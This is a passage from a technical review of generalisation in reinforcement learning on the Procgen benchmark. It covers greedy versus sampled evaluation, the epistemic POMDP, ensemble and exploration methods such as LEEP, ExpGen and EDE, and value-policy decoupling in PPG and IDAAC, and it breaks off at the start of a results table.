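In Miner, the sampled policy scores about five times as much as random play, while the greedy version of the same network scores half as much as random play. This held in all six runs. The greedy policy also has the smaller gap, so comparing only the gaps would suggest that it generalises better. But greedy play scored higher than sampling in all six FruitBot runs and in five of the six BossFight runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

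Miner and Heist have almost the same sampled gap, 1.55 and 1.54, but the gaps mean quite different things. The Miner agent plays well above chance on new levels and somewhat better on familiar ones. A Heist level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so returns convert directly into success rates. The sampled policy completes about 29% of new Heist levels, random play about 32%, and the greedy policy about 5%. The difference between 29% and 32% is well within the noise, but Keshari could not show that the sampled policy and random play are equivalent.

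Longer training did not help on new levels in Heist. After 25 million steps, the sampled return on training levels had risen from 4.42 to 6.94, while the return on new levels was 3.00, still no better than random. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 entirely through better play on the training levels. In FruitBot it grew from 1.22 to 5.92, partly because the return on new levels fell from 22.89 to 20.96. These longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause. Even so, the runs show that a gap describes one agent at one point in training rather than a fixed property of the algorithm.

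### Why the likeliest action can do worse than chance

It is strange that a trained network should do worse than random play by taking the actions it rates highest. Keshari considers two explanations.

A greedy agent can get stuck. Procgen's games are deterministic. Suppose that at some junction the policy gives going right a probability of 0.30 and going left 0.28, for no good reason. If going right leads to a dead end and back to the same picture, a greedy agent without memory will keep going right until time runs out. A sampled policy goes left nearly as often as right and soon escapes, as does a random one. A method can also use this randomness deliberately, as the next section discusses.

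The other explanation is that some of the 15 actions shared by Procgen's games can be duplicates. In Miner, for example, the three leftward moves all do the same thing. If the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.15 and gives "up" 0.20, the total probability of going left is 0.45, but the greedy rule picks "up" because it is the most probable single action.

Keshari tested which actions have the same effect by copying 400 states from each game and trying every action from each one. Two actions counted as equivalent in a state if they led to the same picture, reward and ending over that step and the next four. The number of distinct actions ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot.

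Keshari then tested the second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest total. The agent now made a different kind of move on 38% of steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but its return did not improve significantly in any of the eight games. Miner's return fell from 0.60 to 0.47 and Heist's from 0.45 to 0.08. This counts against split probabilities as the main cause and leaves getting stuck as the better candidate. It is not conclusive, because the groups of equivalent actions came from states that random play reaches, and those actions may not be equivalent in the states that a trained agent reaches. StarPilot's return fell by 3.2 when the probabilities were added up, which suggests that some actions were wrongly grouped.

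### What policy entropy shows

Researchers often look at a policy's entropy to judge whether it has finished learning. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

A policy's entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln 15 or about 2.71, when all 15 actions are equally likely. It is natural to assume that a policy with high entropy plays almost at random.

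Keshari found that this assumption fails in Procgen because of the duplicate actions. A policy that is certain it should go left, but spreads its probability evenly over three identical leftward moves, still has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10. The total splits exactly into two parts:

$$H = H_{\text{groups}} + \sum_g P(g)\,H(a \mid g)$$

The first part of the entropy is uncertainty about which group of equivalent actions to take. The second is the spread within each group, which has no effect on play and made up between 32% and 66% of the total in the eight games. In Miner, merging equivalent actions reduced the entropy from 2.08 to 0.72.

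Keshari's own cut-off of 2.0 for raw entropy flags six of the eight games as having suspiciously undecided policies. In four of them (FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), the sampled policies are clearly better than random play on new levels. BossFight is uncertain, and only Heist looks like chance. High entropy is therefore a reason to measure the random floor, but it can't replace that measurement.

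### What published code does

Eleven of the twelve Procgen codebases in Keshari's audit test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample their policy-gradient agents' actions in those tests. In nine of them, the evaluation code does not set the action-selection rule explicitly but inherits sampling from a default setting or from the training loop. The two exceptions are Impoola and UCB-DrAC, a project on automatic data augmentation.

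Six of the eleven compute their test score during training, as a running average over recent episodes. This average mixes results from several versions of the policy, so it doesn't exactly measure the performance of any one of them. Those six compute their training score with the same kind of average, so the two scores are at least comparable. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and the audit covers only the released code, which may differ from the scripts that produced the published numbers.

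The action rule can also differ within one study. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, the training curve averages the last 100 episodes with sampled actions, while the main evaluation plays one greedy episode on each of the 200 training levels. The two curves also cover different mixes of levels and versions of the policy, so a reader cannot attribute a difference between them to the action rule alone.

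### How far Keshari's results reach

The agents in Keshari's study are weak. Their mean normalised score on new levels was 0.19, while PPO reaches about 0.33 across all 16 games after the standard 25 million steps. This is partly because training was short, and probably also because Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards. Stronger agents tend to have more deterministic policies, so the two action rules should agree, as they nearly do in StarPilot. The large effect in Miner may not hold with longer training, which Keshari did not test. The effect in Heist did hold after 25 million steps, when greedy play still scored 0.92, far below random play.

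The study is also limited to one algorithm and half of the Procgen games. It has only six runs per game, which is too few to give a clear result on BigFish and BossFight. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first round of results. An agent can also beat random play without playing well. The Dodgeball and CoinRun agents both beat it, but they score only −0.02 and 0.14 when measured against the policy that cannot see.

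The basic argument still holds, because it needs only one clear case, and Heist provides one. The poor results on Heist aren't limited to Keshari's agents. In Klein and colleagues' fully trained runs, the best of the seven agents scored 3.7 on new Heist levels after 25 million steps of training, a very small margin over Keshari's random baseline of 3.15, though the two evaluations differ in their details.

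### What a report of a gap should contain

Heist also shows that two networks' gaps can differ when there is hardly any generalisation to compare. After 25 million steps, neither of Keshari's two networks had a return on new levels that was clearly different from random play. Their gaps were 4.47 and 3.41, a highly significant difference, but this is not evidence that the second network generalises better.

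A reader can avoid such mistakes only if the report gives enough information:

- the returns on training levels and on new levels, game by game, and not just the difference between them;
- the number of training levels, the difficulty setting and the number of training steps;
- the action rule, which must be the same on both sets of levels;
- one fixed checkpoint for both returns, not an average taken during training;
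- the random floor on both sets, since one set may happen to be easier than the other;
- the seeds that select the test levels, and statistical tests chosen before the analysis.

The choice of test levels can change whether a difference between agents is statistically significant. Procgen draws new test levels for each evaluation unless the researcher fixes the seed. Keshari compared the two networks' returns on three draws of new Heist levels, using the same trained agents each time, and the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27.

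After 8 million training steps on 200 easy Miner levels, PPO with sampled actions scored 7.48 on those levels and 5.93 on new ones. Random play scored 1.24 and 1.17, respectively.

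## Why can the best policy on the training levels be a poor policy on new ones?

A policy that plays its training levels perfectly never has to recover from a mistake there. On new levels it will make mistakes, and its return will depend on what it does next. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that supervised learning doesn't have this difficulty. A supervised network gives one answer per example, while an agent acts many times in an episode and can learn something from each failure. The best policy on the training levels doesn't use this information because it doesn't need it there.

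### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the argument with a game that is almost ordinary image classification. At the start of an episode, the agent receives a picture of an item of clothing and has to guess what it is. If the guess is correct, the episode ends. If it is wrong, the agent loses one point and guesses again at the same picture. With enough training, an agent can learn the label of every training picture, so the best policy in training is to give the correct label on the first guess.

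On a new picture, the agent can't be sure. Suppose its training supports a probability of 0.6 that the picture shows a shirt, 0.3 a coat and 0.1 a dress. An agent that works by elimination guesses "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". It makes no wrong guesses with probability 0.6, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5.

A policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture does much worse. It guesses "shirt" every time, so with probability 0.4 it never gets the answer right. Ghosh and colleagues end each episode after 20 guesses, which limits the average loss to 0.4 × 20 = 8 points.

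Elimination requires the agent to remember its earlier guesses. An agent without memory can still avoid getting stuck by guessing at random, with a fixed probability for each label. Let p be the agent's belief in a label y and q the probability of guessing it. If y is correct, the agent needs 1/q guesses on average, of which 1/q − 1 are wrong. The expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

$$L(q) = \sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y} - 1\right) = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1$$

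The probabilities q must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another can't reduce the loss, so p/q² must be the same for every label. This makes q proportional to the square root of p:

$$q_y = \frac{\sqrt{p_y}}{\sum_z \sqrt{p_z}}, \qquad L = \Big(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y}\Big)^2 - 1$$

In the example, the three square roots add up to 1.6385. The best memoryless agent guesses "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%, and makes an average of 1.6385² − 1, or about 1.68, wrong guesses. Guessing in proportion to the beliefs themselves would average exactly 2, the same as guessing uniformly among the three labels. Taking square roots gives unlikely labels a larger share of the guesses, which helps because an agent that rarely tries the correct label can keep losing points for a long time.

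Always choosing the most likely label would be the best policy if the agent had only one guess, as in supervised learning. It is a bad policy here only because the episode continues and the agent can guess again.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures from FashionMNIST, a standard set of clothing images in ten categories. The agent gave a picture the same label at every step, even when that label was wrong. One variant used the same policy for its first guess and then guessed uniformly at random, while another worked by elimination. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worse than both variants on new ones. Since the random variant used the same trained network as DQN, its advantage came entirely from what it did after a wrong guess.

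### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues turn the example into a general theory by starting from D, everything the agent could have observed on its training levels. Many possible versions of the game fit D but differ on other levels. Given some prior beliefs about games, each version M has a posterior probability P(M | D). In the clothing game, a version assigns a label to every picture, including those the agent hasn't seen.

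The epistemic POMDP is a partially observable decision process built from these versions ("epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge). At the start of each episode, the process draws a version M from the posterior. The agent plays the whole episode in that version and receives the usual observations, but never observes which version it is in. A policy's expected return in this process is

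$$J_{\text{epi}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, provided that the prior beliefs are right. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best for generalisation. A game that shows its full state can still be partially observable for an agent with limited training. For example, a picture of a shirt contains everything needed to identify the shirt, but the agent does not know for certain how to interpret it.

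The idea comes from Bayesian reinforcement learning, where researchers had mostly used it to study exploration. It is also close to meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to another. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to model-based learning and explains how it differs from meta-learning. Meta-learning involves a real distribution of tasks, whereas the epistemic POMDP has one true environment and a distribution that only describes what the agent doesn't know about it.

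Results about POMDPs now apply to generalisation. In general, the best policy needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about which version the agent is in. Elimination is an example. The best policy without memory generally chooses some actions at random, as the square-root rule does. A later section describes agents that adapt through memory on a much larger scale.

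### Why training success and added randomness are not enough

Ghosh and colleagues use a small example to show that a policy can be optimal in nearly all of the versions that fit the training data and still have a poor expected return. Suppose that the agent can "stay", which always gives a reward of 0, or "switch", which gives a reward of 1 in 99% of the versions and −200 in the remaining 1%. Always switching is optimal with probability 99%, but its expected reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 per step. Picking between the two actions at random halves the expected loss. Because the penalty can be made arbitrarily large, the expected return of a policy that is almost always optimal can be arbitrarily low.

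The best action may even be one that is suboptimal in every version. Suppose there are two equally likely versions and two ways to switch. The first gains 1 point in version A and loses 2 in version B, and the second does the reverse. Each switch loses half a point on average, so the best memoryless policy is to stay, although staying is not optimal in either version. No combination of the two optimal policies would lead the agent to stay.

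A common remedy for overconfident policies is an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent during training for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Ghosh and colleagues show that this gives exactly the right policy in one special case, but they also construct a case where it fails. In the failing case, the agent moves down a tree, choosing left or right at each branch, and the goal is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row. If the agent misses the goal, it starts again from the top.

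The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the top and then keeps going that way, so it succeeds on half of its descents. If the policy must keep at least a 10% chance of a different action at every step, its chance of reaching the goal on a descent in a 50-level tree falls to at most 0.5 × 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.3%. A policy with no randomness fails too, because it never tries the other side. The agent needs to be random where it is uncertain and decisive everywhere else, but an entropy bonus encourages randomness at every step.

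These examples prove that such failures are possible, but not that they are common in real games. One reason to think they do occur there is that, as described earlier, agents playing Miner and Heist greedily scored below random play, probably because they got stuck repeating the same mistake.

### LEEP: four policies linked by a penalty

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a game played from images. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It works as follows:

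1. Draw four new sets of levels from the 200 training levels, with replacement, so that some levels appear more than once and others not at all. Each set stands for one version of the game that the agent might have seen.
2. Start four policy networks, one for each set, and let each play only the levels in its own set.
3. Update each policy with PPO, but add a penalty for differing from a combined policy.
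4. At test time, act according to the combined policy.

The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales these values to add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{link}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_j \pi_j(a' \mid s)}$$

Suppose that at a junction three policies go left with a probability of 0.9 and the fourth goes right with a probability of 0.9. Averaging them would give left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. LEEP's combined policy gives each 0.5, because it keeps any option that at least one policy makes likely. If all four go left with a probability of 0.9, the combined policy does too. LEEP therefore acts at random mainly where its policies differ.

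The penalty comes from a theorem that gives a lower bound on the combined policy's return. Averaged over the four sets of levels, this return is at least the average return of the four policies minus a term that grows with their distance from the combined policy. That term contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at the usual discount of γ = 0.999, so the bound is far too weak to predict performance in Procgen. In practice, the strength of the penalty was chosen by a search on Maze.

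Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games known for large gaps between scores on training levels and new ones, using 200 training levels and five runs per game. LEEP scored higher on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained network, but LEEP's did not. Removing the penalty or replacing the maximum with an average reduced LEEP's score in Maze. LEEP's four policies together used as many game steps as the single PPO agent, but they needed four graphics processors.

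Later results on other games were much less favourable to LEEP. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran the original LEEP code on all 16 games. On new levels, it scored 3.2 in StarPilot, against 24.9 for PPO, and 1.1 in Miner, against 7.8 for PPO. Its training scores in these games were nearly as low, so LEEP had failed to learn them even on the training levels.

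### Mazes with hidden walls

Many methods try to improve generalisation by making the agent ignore irrelevant features of the image, such as colours and backgrounds. Zisselman and colleagues designed an experiment to show why this is not enough. They hid the walls and the goal of Procgen's Maze, so the agent could see only a green dot marking its own position. They also kept the colours fixed, so the image contained almost nothing irrelevant.

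An agent with a memory trained on 128 mazes and learned to solve about 85% of them. It could find the walls by bumping into them, work out from its movements which maze it was in, and follow the route it had memorised. On new mazes, its success rate never rose above its level before training.

The best policy for the training mazes depends on identifying which maze the agent is in, which is useless in a new maze. Changing the images the agent sees can't fix this, because the agent's movements alone are enough to tell the training mazes apart. This probably explains why IDAAC, a method that trains the agent's features to ignore details specific to a level, does no better than plain PPO in new ordinary mazes (both succeed 56% of the time), even though it scores more than six times as much as PPO in BigFish.

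### ExpGen: exploring when the ensemble disagrees

An agent that searches a maze systematically does not need to recognise it. Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained agents to explore, with no reward for reaching the goal. At each step, they shrank the current picture to 21 by 21 pixels and compared it with the earlier pictures from the same episode. The reward was

$$r_t = \log \lVert x_t - x_t^{(2)} \rVert$$

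where x is the current picture and x⁽²⁾ is the second most similar earlier one. Returning to a familiar place earns little, so the agent learns to keep finding new ones. It also has a memory, which helps it avoid places it has already visited.

This skill carried over to new levels much better than reward-seeking did. The table shows the gap as a percentage of the training score for agents trained on 200 levels.

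| Game | Gap when trained to explore | Gap when trained for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The explorers had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. In Maze, the agent reached more than 90% of the score of a hand-written wall-following rule, so bad exploration alone doesn't explain the small gap. But 1.7% is a favourable figure, since a separate set of Maze runs by the same researchers gave 7.7% for the reward above and up to 19.7% when they compared the picture with a less similar one.

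Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration generalises because the policy contains no information about where the rewards are on the training levels, so it has less to memorise. They leave a proper theory as an open question.

Their algorithm, ExpGen, uses the exploring policy only when the agent is uncertain:

1. Train one policy with memory to explore.
2. Train ten policies without memory to maximise the ordinary reward, starting each from different random weights.
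3. At each step of a test level, have all ten policies choose an action. If enough of them agree (six in Maze), take that action.
4. If too few agree, follow the exploring policy for a random number of steps, usually only a few, and then check for agreement again.

The random number of steps prevents a loop in which the explorer moves the agent one way and the ensemble immediately moves it back. The table gives average returns on new levels after training on 200 levels, with ten runs per game.

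| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.0 | 39.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

A solved maze is worth 10 points, so ExpGen's score of 8.3 means it solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best. ExpGen's result in Heist is more striking, because PPO does no better than random play there. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random actions, the score in Maze fell to 6.2, or 62% of mazes solved. Most of the improvement therefore comes from exploring well rather than from the ensemble alone.

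The results support Ghosh and colleagues' explanation for Maze and Heist. In BigFish, adding ExpGen to IDAAC makes no difference, and nearly all of the improvement over PPO comes from IDAAC. Across all 16 games, ExpGen with IDAAC outscores IDAAC alone with a probability of about 0.6, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

### What ExpGen costs

ExpGen requires eleven trained networks instead of one, but more experience doesn't seem to explain its advantage. PPO still scored only 5.8 in Maze and 2.5 in Heist after 50 million steps, twice the usual number.

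The number of policies that must agree also varies by game, with eight of the ten required in Heist but only one in StarPilot, CoinRun and three other games. A single policy always agrees with itself, so under this rule the agent never explores in those five games. Zisselman and colleagues report test scores for parts of their search for good settings, so the tuning may have favoured the test levels somewhat.

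Exploring at test time also works only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A wrong turn in Maze wastes a few steps, but a wrong jump in CoinRun can end the episode. Zisselman and colleagues warn that in some domains a single wrong action could be disastrous. They suggest training a second ensemble to estimate how much worse each action is than the alternatives, so that the agent could rule out dangerous actions.

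### Exploring during training instead

An agent can also explore more during training, so that fewer situations are new to it later. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates the benefit on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent always starts in one corner during training and in another at test time, while the goal stays in the same place. It stores a separate value for every square and action in a table instead of using a neural network, so a poor learned representation cannot explain a failure.

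Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring, with 100 runs each. One is the usual method of sometimes acting at random, and the other adds a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried in a given square. Agents using either method soon found the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the agents that acted at random did poorly and inconsistently, while those with the bonus reliably found the best route. The agents with the bonus had kept visiting squares that were useless for the training task, and so had learned what to do there.

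A table of visit counts doesn't work for images, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), a form of Q-learning that estimates the agent's uncertainty. Instead of one expected return for each action, the network predicts a range of possible returns, divided into N quantiles. Several output layers, called heads, each make their own prediction. The uncertainty that counts for exploration is the disagreement between the heads on each quantile:

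$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{Var}_i\big[\theta_{ij}(s,a)\big]$$

Here θ is head i's prediction of quantile j. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of Q plus a multiple of σ. Suppose two training levels show the same picture, and jumping leads to 10 points on one and 0 on the other. Once all the heads have learned this, they agree on the range, however wide it is, and the agent has no reason to keep testing the jump. If the heads predict different ranges, more experience should help.

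This distinction mattered in Procgen, where exploring based on total uncertainty, which includes the width of the range, gave significantly worse results on new levels. EDE more than doubled the interquartile mean score of the Q-learning method it was built on and roughly matched IDAAC on the ordinary mean. It also scored 11.7% in Crafter, a survival game, compared with 4.6% for PPO. But Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so it does not test agents trained on a limited set of levels. Better exploration can also raise test scores by helping the agent learn the training levels faster, and the Procgen scores do not separate this effect from better generalisation. EDE needs more computation because of its ensemble.

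In the grid example, the agent could have visited every test situation during training. That isn't possible in Procgen, where a new level may have a background or layout that no training level contains. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) explains why exploration might still help, using a cross-shaped grid with a goal in the middle and four training tasks. Each task starts the agent on a different arm and has its own background colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone is enough to predict the right direction, so the agent can learn "red means down" and fail when the background is purple. If the agent visits all four arms against every background, the colour no longer predicts the right action, so it has to use its position instead.

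The Explore-Go algorithm adds a phase of exploration to the start of each training episode:

1. Draw a random number of steps between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Follow an exploring policy for that many steps, ignoring the reward.
3. Hand over to PPO, which plays the rest of the episode and learns only from that part.

On the cross, this greatly improved PPO's performance with new background colours. On Procgen, Weltevrede and colleagues found no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go seemed to do better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot and slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja. They suspect that their exploring policy was too weak to reach interesting new places. The exploration steps also count towards the training budget, although PPO learns nothing from them.

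### Copying a policy many times

An ensemble can also help without exploration at test time. In policy distillation, a newly initialised network (the student) learns to copy the actions of a trained one (the teacher). Researchers had noticed that the student sometimes plays new levels better than its teacher. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that suggests how to use this effect.

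They consider tasks with a symmetry. In their example, a robot arm must touch a target, and its shoulder can be at any point on a circle around that target. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best. The training levels cover only some of the rotations. If N students copy a teacher that is optimal on the training levels, and the agent uses the average of their outputs, the shortfall from optimal play is at most

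$$J^* - J \le K\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

with high probability. Here κ measures how far a test rotation can be from the nearest training rotation, and K, C₁ and C₂ are constants. More students reduce the second term, because averaging cancels the random differences between networks. Only more varied data can reduce the first.

The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, actions that are a single number, and an environment in which small changes have small effects. The experiments with the robot arm used ordinary networks. With four shoulder positions in training, one student scored 0.78 on new positions, ten students scored 0.86 and a hundred scored 0.98. The score on the training positions was 1.17. A single student with eight training positions scored 1.11, so doubling the number of positions helped more than using a hundred students.

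More varied data can help even when it comes from the same training levels. When the arm's starting pose also varied between levels, one student scored 0.39. Adding recordings from random poses on the same four training levels raised the score to 0.49.

Weltevrede and colleagues also tested the idea on a grid world of four connected rooms, which lacks the symmetry that the theorem requires. The teacher, a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go, scored 0.92 on its training levels and 0.74 on new ones. Ten students that learned from its play after an exploration phase did significantly better than the teacher on new levels, and collecting the recordings took only about 12% more game steps. However, these environments are small, and the study does not test the method on Procgen.

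### When generalisation is intractable

More training levels would reduce the agent's uncertainty, but might not be enough. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove that finding a policy that works across similar environments can take an exponential number of trials, even if the agent can sample new environments without limit.

Suppose a collection of environments has the same states and actions, and an episode lasts H steps with a total reward of at most 1. For any state and action, the reward differs between two environments by at most ξ_r, and the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ξ_tr. By a classical result, the value of any policy then differs between two environments by at most H(ξ_r + ξ_tr). If the differences are much smaller than 1/H, the agent can solve one environment and use the same policy in the others.

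Generalisation becomes hard when the differences between environments are around 1/H. Malik and colleagues define a condition called Weak Proximity, which requires the environments to have similar rewards and transitions, and a single policy to be near-optimal from the starting state in all of them. They construct a collection of environments that meets this condition and is easy in other ways. The transitions are identical and deterministic, a simple policy solves each environment, an efficient algorithm can find that policy, and the agent can test any state without travelling there. Even so, the number of trials needed to get within 0.25 of the best simple policy's average return grows exponentially with H or with the number of features that describe a state and action, whichever gives fewer trials.

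The proof uses a tree of choices in which one route works in every environment, but small differences in reward make it hard to find. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has about 10¹⁵ routes. Solving environments one at a time doesn't reveal the shared route, because each environment also has good routes of its own.

A stronger condition, Strong Proximity, removes the problem in a limited setting. It requires the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, not just from the start. If the environments also share deterministic transitions and the agent can efficiently estimate the best achievable return from any state, it can build a good sequence of actions one step at a time. At each step, it samples many environments, tries each action in all of them and keeps the action with the highest average estimated return. The number of trials then grows only polynomially. The method needs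 shared transitions because they ensure that the same actions lead to the same state in every environment.

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) also proves a lower bound on the chance of getting a near-optimal policy for a particular test environment from training alone. It therefore also studies the case where the agent can keep learning in the test environment.

Malik and colleagues' lower bound is for the worst case, and CoinRun agents do close the gap between training and new levels when they train on enough levels. Their positive result doesn't cover games like CoinRun, where the transitions differ between levels because the walls and pits are in different places. They suggest that the result might apply if the agent already knew how to map states from different environments to shared features, such as the meaning of traffic signs in different countries. But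 an agent usually has to learn such features from data, and their lower bound implies that learning them can also take exponentially many trials in the worst case.

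## How does learning a value function lead agents to memorise levels?

PPO needs its value function only during training, to judge how good its actions were. But the value function and the policy usually share most of one network, so the policy also acts on the features that the network learns for predicting returns. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that predicting returns requires details of individual levels that the policy doesn't need.

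### Two Ninja levels

Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the character earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Two training levels start with the character, platform and bombs in the same positions, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A trained PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue level in 50.

The right action at the start of both levels is to move right. The values of the two starting positions are different, because the reward in the blue level is further away. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are

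$$V_{\text{black}} = 0.99^{24} \times 10 \approx 7.9, \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 0.99^{50} \times 10 \approx 6.1$$

Most of each level is off screen, so the positions of the character and the bombs aren't enough to work out how far away the goal is. To predict both values correctly, the network has to recognise the level, which it can do from the background colour alone. On a new level, the colour no longer indicates how far away the goal is. If the policy uses the same features, its actions can come to depend on the colour too.

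Raileanu and Fergus actually used a discount factor of 0.999 on Procgen, which makes the two values about 9.8 and 9.5, so an agent gains less from recognising the level. Their PPO agent, trained on 200 levels, still predicted a higher value for the shorter level. Over one Ninja episode, its predictions rose in nearly a straight line from the start to the goal, as the true value does. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend, and it predicted returns less accurately but played new levels better.

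They also trained PPO on six sets of between 200 and 10,000 levels, and found that agents with larger value errors did better on new levels. This is weak evidence, because a larger training set would raise both value error and performance on new levels even if the value function had no effect on the policy. A better test keeps the training levels fixed and changes how the network learns.

### Why separate networks fail to train

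In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested the obvious remedy by training PPO agents on Procgen with separate networks for the policy and the value function. These agents learned far less than agents with a shared network, and in many games they made no visible progress even on the training levels.

Raileanu and Fergus attribute this to how little the policy can learn from its own updates. Each update depends on the advantage of the action the agent took, and this number is noisy and often close to zero when rewards are rare. The value loss gives the network a target at every step. In a shared network, the early layers learn much of how to interpret the image from this steadier signal. Separate networks often work well when the agent receives a short list of numbers instead of an image.

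Phasic policy gradient (PPG) keeps that signal but restricts when it reaches the policy. It alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the agent runs 32 rounds of PPO with separate policy and value networks.
2. In the auxiliary phase, it goes over all the data from those rounds six more times. The policy network has a spare value output, and the agent now trains this output to predict returns, which puts useful features into the policy network.

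A penalty stops the auxiliary phase from changing the agent's behaviour. The policy network minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_\pi(s) - \hat{V}\big)^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big]$$

where V̂ is the target return and KL measures how far the action probabilities have moved from those at the start of the phase. A version with a single network, which blocks the value signal from the shared layers during the policy phase, performed almost as well. Keeping the two kinds of update apart in time therefore seems to matter more than having two networks.

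Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster and didn't test it on held-out levels. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that PPG also generalises better, and that its auxiliary phase trains on many times more data than a single policy update. But PPG still puts information about returns into the policy network. Raileanu and Fergus found that its value predictions rose through an episode just as PPO's did.

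### IDAAC

Raileanu and Fergus looked for a training signal as steady as the value loss but less tied to the level. They chose the advantage. In their decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC), one network learns the value function and a separate one has two outputs, the policy and an estimate A of the advantage of each action. The policy network learns from the PPO objective, an entropy bonus and the loss

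$$L_A = \big(A(s_t, a_t) - \hat{A}_t\big)^2$$

The value network supplies the target Â, but the value loss never changes the policy network.

The two Ninja levels show why predicting advantages could help. Standing still for one step and then playing as before loses 1% of the value, which is 0.079 points in the black level and 0.061 in the blue one. The two values differ by 1.8 points, but these two advantages differ by only 0.018, so learning the background colour does much less to reduce the network's prediction error. A fatal jump, however, loses the whole remaining value of 7.9 or 6.1, so its advantages differ as much as the values do. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages improves generalisation.

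IDAAC (the I stands for "invariant") also tries to remove information about how far through the level the agent is. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode. It outputs D, the probability that the first of the pair came earlier. The discriminator trains to get the order right, while the policy network trains to make this impossible by minimising

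$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - D)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when D is 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than chance. It is 1.20 when D is 0.9. If the features can't be used to tell which observation came first, they can't be used to tell how many steps remain either.

### Better generalisation or better training?

The table gives average scores on the 16 Procgen games after training on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, scaled so that PPO scores 100 on each set of levels. UCB-DrAC alters the training images automatically, an approach the next section covers.

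| Agent | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

PPG does best on the training levels and IDAAC on new ones, as one would expect if value features help training and harm generalisation. This pattern is less consistent in individual games. Each cell below gives the return on training levels, followed by the return on new levels.

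| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
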